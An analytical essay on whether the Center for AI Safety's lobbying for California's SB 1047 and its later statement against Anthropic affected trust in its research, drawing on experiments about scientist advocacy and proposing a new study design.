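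There is a case for judging Anthropic more strictly than its rivals, because a company that recruits people and raises money by presenting itself as cautious should expect others to check whether it is. But readers who saw only the statement might conclude that they would be safer with a rival that had promised less.

Even if the statement put off some investors, plenty of others seem to have wanted the shares. Hiscott and Hendrycks put Anthropic's initial valuation at $1.5 trillion, and Nolan reports that it ended the first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion.

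### Who distrusts CAIS now

Nobody has measured trust in CAIS over time, so we can only judge whether it rose or fell by who attacked the organization and who was willing to support it. On that evidence, distrust shifted from one group to another more than it increased overall.

In 2023, suspicion of CAIS came mostly from people who study AI's present harms and thought it was helping large companies. In 2024, the suspicion came from investors and open-source developers who thought the Action Fund's bill would hurt them. By November 2026, members of both groups had signed a CAIS statement. Torres and Verdon only had to agree with three sentences about a company they disliked, so their signatures don't necessarily show that they had come to trust CAIS.

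Critics accused the companies that signed CAIS's first statement, including Anthropic, of regulatory capture. Three years later, CAIS made the same accusation against Anthropic, while others still made it against the safety movement. In September, Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, an article in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, that Anthropic's allies were backing groups that warn about AI. Some of the accounts that Johnston studied that month accused people giving such warnings of helping to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, an accusation that is hard to make against CAIS after its 2026 statement.

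CAIS lost some of its old alliances over this. Amodei signed its 2023 statement and was the target of its 2026 one, and CAIS would now struggle to get the heads of the leading AI companies to sign the same statement. The lobbying contributed to that break, because SB 1047 forced companies that had agreed about the danger to take a position on a law. But the split with Anthropic had other causes, including the change to the company's safety policy and the race to build self-improving AI, and might well have happened even if CAIS had never had a lobbying partner.

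## Does lobbying lower the credibility of research?

Many scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they take sides on policy. Nobody seems to have tested this for CAIS, but researchers have run experiments on how people react to climate scientists, a scientific journal and academics on Twitter. People mostly accepted scientists who argued for a policy, but trusted them less if they showed support for a party.

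### Arguing for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of Dr. Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of new findings to a call for a specific policy. One of Kotcher's co-authors described the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Wilson kept his credibility when he argued for cutting carbon emissions from coal plants, and lost some only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes that loss as slight.

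The nuclear exception suggests that people were reacting to the policy rather than to a scientist promoting one. But the test was mild, because participants saw only a post in which Wilson advertised an interview. Eos also noted that people might have reacted differently if the advocate had been an institution. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned scientists not to take the study as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

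*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested something closer to lobbying, because its fictional Dr. Wilson asked for legislation. The 2,453 American adults in the study were each randomly assigned one of twelve versions of a newspaper article on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions Wilson only described the danger. In others he also called for a mild law, such as one requiring signs about hand washing, or a controversial one, such as one making flu shots compulsory for all Americans.

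Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary). Calling for any of the other controversial laws did not measurably lower it, and calling for the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points. Calling for the mild laws on severe weather and climate change raised it by nearly 0.3 points. So a scientist can ask for a law, even a controversial one, without losing credibility.

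*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment that also found a benefit. In January 2025, 996 people read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the scientist told readers to get rid of their tiles. Those who read the second version found him more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. They were no more likely to feel called to action. The researchers had deliberately chosen a subject that few people argue about.

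Van Sebille and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Cologna and others, in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said climate scientists should advocate for specific policies. When a hypothetical scientist did so, people thought him less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. Most of these experiments average several qualities into one credibility score, which can hide a loss of perceived objectivity. For CAIS, that loss would matter most, because readers of a benchmark can believe its makers are honest and well-meaning and still suspect that they chose the questions to suit their cause.

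The evidence is mixed. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that the public should change its behavior or that the government should change its policies.

### Taking a party's side

The largest loss of trust came from the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in October 2020. The following summer, the researcher Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults and told half of them about the endorsement and the rest about the journal's new visual design. Zhang describes the results in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*.

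Trump supporters' belief that *Nature* was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, about three times the effect of the compulsory flu shots, and their belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose, but by much less. Zhang then offered everyone articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9% of those who had. The endorsement didn't change participants' opinions of the candidates.

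Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*. They found weaker evidence for Zhang's finding that the endorsement also reduced trust in scientists generally.

Individual academics also lose credibility when they show their politics. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political leanings showed in their tweets, then repeated the experiment with 2,000 more. Compared with neutral academics, strong Republicans seemed 39% less credible and strong Democrats 11% less. Moderate Republicans seemed 9% less credible and moderate Democrats 7% less. In a further experiment, economists who only tweeted about research on a politically charged subject lost credibility with Republicans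 who disliked its message. Researchers can therefore lose credibility with some readers through their subject alone, without lobbying or naming a party.

### Where CAIS fits

| Experiment | Who took a side | On what | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | A scientist | Climate policy | Almost none, except a slight fall over nuclear power |
| Beall and colleagues | A scientist | Legislation on four subjects | Fell for compulsory flu shots, rose for three other laws |
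| van Sebille and colleagues | A scientist | Greener gardens | Rose |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Individual academics | Party politics | Fell, most for the strongest partisans |
| Zhang | A journal | A presidential candidate | Fell sharply among the other side's supporters |

CAIS is an institution, like *Nature*, but its partner lobbied for a policy, like Dr. Wilson. None of these experiments tested that combination, paid lobbyists, or a campaign lasting months.

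In 2024, CAIS's situation was closer to Dr. Wilson's. Support for SB 1047 did not follow party lines. A Democrat wrote the bill, a Democratic governor vetoed it, Democrats in Congress opposed it and Elon Musk supported it. It would also have placed duties on only a few large companies, whereas compulsory flu shots would have affected everyone. Most Californians polled supported the bill. On this evidence, the campaign probably did little harm to CAIS's credibility with the general public.

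By 2026 the comparison with *Nature* fit better. The Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, and political committees on both sides of AI policy were spending heavily on elections. The MisAnthropic Statement also somewhat resembled an endorsement, because CAIS was asking people to reject a named company. Anthropic's admirers and customers might react as Trump supporters did to *Nature*.

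There is little research on trust in AI experts specifically. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter et al., 2025) surveyed a panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025. People rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mostly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But their opinions of AI scientists depended less on their politics than their opinions of the other two groups did. AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Dror Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center when the study came out in June 2025. Much of the partisan fighting over AI safety came later.

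A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at nonprofits, university researchers and international bodies. One in five people trusted nobody. The institute is itself a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, and the finding covers nonprofit researchers in general, so it is weak evidence of how much people trust a group with a lobbying partner.

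The general public isn't CAIS's most important audience. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, the only people who can judge whether a method is sound. Legislators' staff are a third audience, and they may care more than the public or scientists do about who is lobbying them.

Governments can also stop treating a group as a neutral adviser. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke gives the example of a petition scientists signed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield proposed in the 1980s. He argues that because of the petition, the country lost an independent expert assessment of the plan. CAIS, which is known for its petitions, now hopes to brief the Pentagon.

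### Official reports after the veto

If lobbying had damaged the credibility of CAIS's research, the effect should have been visible in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts, with Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, as one of its three leaders, to advise the state on advanced AI. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) released their report on June 17, 2025. The experts had strong reason to avoid research from the bill's supporters if they thought the lobbying had compromised it.

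They used some of it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list 145 references, and four of them are connected to CAIS or Hendrycks:

- No. 58 is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on virology. Its nine authors include Hendrycks and the lead authors of the WMDP and HLE papers.
- No. 145 is the 2023 paper by CAIS and Carnegie Mellon researchers on making chatbots ignore their safety training.
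- No. 89 is a comment to a federal agency about models with downloadable weights. Hendrycks is one of its 23 authors.
- No. 118 is a paper on who should have access to AI systems. Hendrycks is one of its seven authors.

Bommasani and colleagues gave the virology test the most prominent role. In a passage on what had changed since the veto, they cited it to show how much models had improved in biology, writing that "OpenAI's o3 model outperforms 94% of expert virologists". They must have added this after publishing a draft in March, since OpenAI released o3 in April. In a report Newsom had requested, they thus used research co-written by Hendrycks as evidence that the danger had grown since Newsom vetoed the Action Fund's bill.

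The sentence is also too strong. OpenAI's model outscored the virologists on a set of questions, which is different from being better at virology. People with no stake in SB 1047 had again turned a test score into a broader claim about ability, as the University of Oxford did with WMDP.

The four references make up less than 3% of the 145, and Bommasani had co-written two of them with Hendrycks, so personal acquaintance may explain those two. WMDP, HLE and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk are all missing. There are simpler explanations for this than a wish to avoid association with CAIS, though that is also possible. Bommasani and colleagues warned that multiple-choice exams can be a poor guide to what models do in practice, which is the main objection to WMDP. HLE tests academic knowledge, not how dangerous a model is. For opinion on the risks, Bommasani and colleagues relied on a larger and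 more recent source, the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts helped produce.

Yoshua Bengio again chaired the second edition of that report, which came out in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank Hendrycks for informally reviewing it as an individual. Roughly 30 civil society organizations also reviewed it, including RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI but not CAIS. The organizers evidently valued Hendrycks's opinion, but it is unclear from the list whether they chose not to include CAIS, or CAIS was too busy or never volunteered. Bengio had signed CAIS's 2023 statement and supported SB 1047, so he had much less reason than the Californians to avoid the group.

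The British government's AI Security Institute provided part of the report's secretariat. Its staff had also helped O'Brien and colleagues find and repair the faults in WMDP's biology questions, almost a year after the veto. Researchers who distrusted everything CAIS produced would more likely have written their own test.

### Companies and opponents

AI companies kept using CAIS's tests after the fight over SB 1047. OpenAI and Google, which had opposed the bill, quoted HLE scores when they launched new models in 2025. Anthropic published a score for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the same month CAIS declared the model unsafe.

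Companies' use of HLE is limited evidence that they trust CAIS. A company promoting a new model needs a hard test that its competitors also use, and HLE quickly became one. The company can report its score without accepting CAIS's views on extinction. Use of WMDP by the bill's opponents would be stronger evidence, because they would be relying on CAIS's judgment about which knowledge is dangerous.

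The California report's use of the virology test is better evidence for the same reason, since Li helped lead the report. But she was one of many contributors and may not have chosen to cite the test.

### Why citation counts can't settle it

It is hard to compare how often researchers cited CAIS before and after the fight over SB 1047. WMDP came out a month after Senator Wiener introduced the bill, so it has no citations from before then. Using the veto as the dividing line leaves fewer than seven months before it, too short a time for most researchers to read a paper, use it and publish their results. HLE appeared only after the veto. MMLU has a long record, but it predates CAIS, and researchers were already moving to harder tests.

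The 2023 paper on chatbots' safety training is a better candidate, since it came out about six months before the bill and fourteen months before the veto. Its citation count would still be hard to interpret because the whole field was growing. Citations could double even as CAIS's reputation suffered, if the field was publishing three times as many papers.

Comparing CAIS with a similar group that didn't lobby would help:

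relative change = (CAIS after ÷ CAIS before) ÷ (other group after ÷ other group before)

Suppose annual citations of a CAIS paper rose from 100 to 180, while those of a similar paper from another group rose from 100 to 240. The relative change would be 1.8 ÷ 2.4, or 0.75, so the CAIS paper would have received 25% fewer citations than if it had kept pace.

Even then, lobbying might not be the cause. The other paper might be better, or its subject might have become popular. Because WMDP's code is free, people would use it whatever they thought of SB 1047. Citations can also be critical, as many of O'Brien and colleagues' references to WMDP were.

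People can also distrust research like this for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints about AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the future of the technology. Some researchers thought the results leaned towards alarm, and the article also discusses the group's funders. CAIS would probably have faced some of this suspicion even without the Action Fund.

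People who discount CAIS's research because of its lobbying would often leave no record of doing so. A legislative aide who sets a study aside because it has CAIS's name on it doesn't publish a rebuttal. A researcher who picks another benchmark rarely explains why, and a journalist may just call someone else. If such people are common, the published record makes CAIS look more trusted than it is.

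### An experiment that could

A better approach would be to show people the same research and change only what they know about its authors. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) applied this approach to AI authorship. People read short arguments about policies such as geoengineering under different labels, and the arguments were just as persuasive when readers knew AI had written them.

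For CAIS, each participant would read a two-page summary of a study with one of four descriptions of its source, chosen at random:

1. No organization.
2. CAIS, described as a research nonprofit.
3. CAIS, with the added fact that it runs a free computing cluster for researchers.
4. CAIS, with the added fact that its executive director is president of the Action Fund, which lobbied for SB 1047.

The gap between the first two would measure the effect of CAIS's general reputation. The third and fourth both give readers an extra fact about CAIS, so the gap between them would measure the effect of the lobbying. Every statement would be true, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

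Researchers testing this would also need to vary the quality of the research. Half the participants could read about the original WMDP biology questions, and the other half about the version that O'Brien and colleagues repaired. Careful readers should trust the repaired test more. If news of the lobbying lowered trust in both versions equally, people would be using it as a crude reason to dismiss the work. If it lowered trust mainly in the flawed version, people would be reading more critically because of it, which is a good reason to disclose the lobbying.

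The direction of the result may also matter. *Values in environmental research* reports some experimental evidence that people judge scientists partly by whether the scientists' conclusions agree with their known values. A second pair of summaries could therefore compare an alarming result, such as *Utility Engineering*, with a reassuring one, such as the 2.5% automation rate in the Remote Labor Index.

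Experiments should measure what people do with a study as well as how much they say they trust it, because the two may differ. Zhang's offer of articles is a good model. Participants could choose which of several full papers to read, and legislative staff could write a short memo on AI risk and decide which studies to cite.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For a standard comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the rule of thumb is:

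people per group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect as large as that of the compulsory flu shots, about 0.27 standard deviations (d), would take roughly 220 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take 1,600 per group. Testing whether the lobbying lowers the credibility of flawed research more than that of sound research takes about four times as many people as measuring an overall effect of the same size.

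Researchers could recruit that many members of the general public, but not that many legislative staff who work on AI. Alabrese and colleagues had a similar problem with journalists. They recruited only 135 and showed each one several profiles instead of one. The same method would work with staff, though anyone who saw two different descriptions of CAIS might guess the purpose of the experiment.

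AI researchers would be even harder to test, because many would recognize WMDP whatever label it carried. The experiment would need a study that CAIS hadn't yet published, so CAIS would have to help. It could do so with little effort by giving an outside team its next few papers a month before release.
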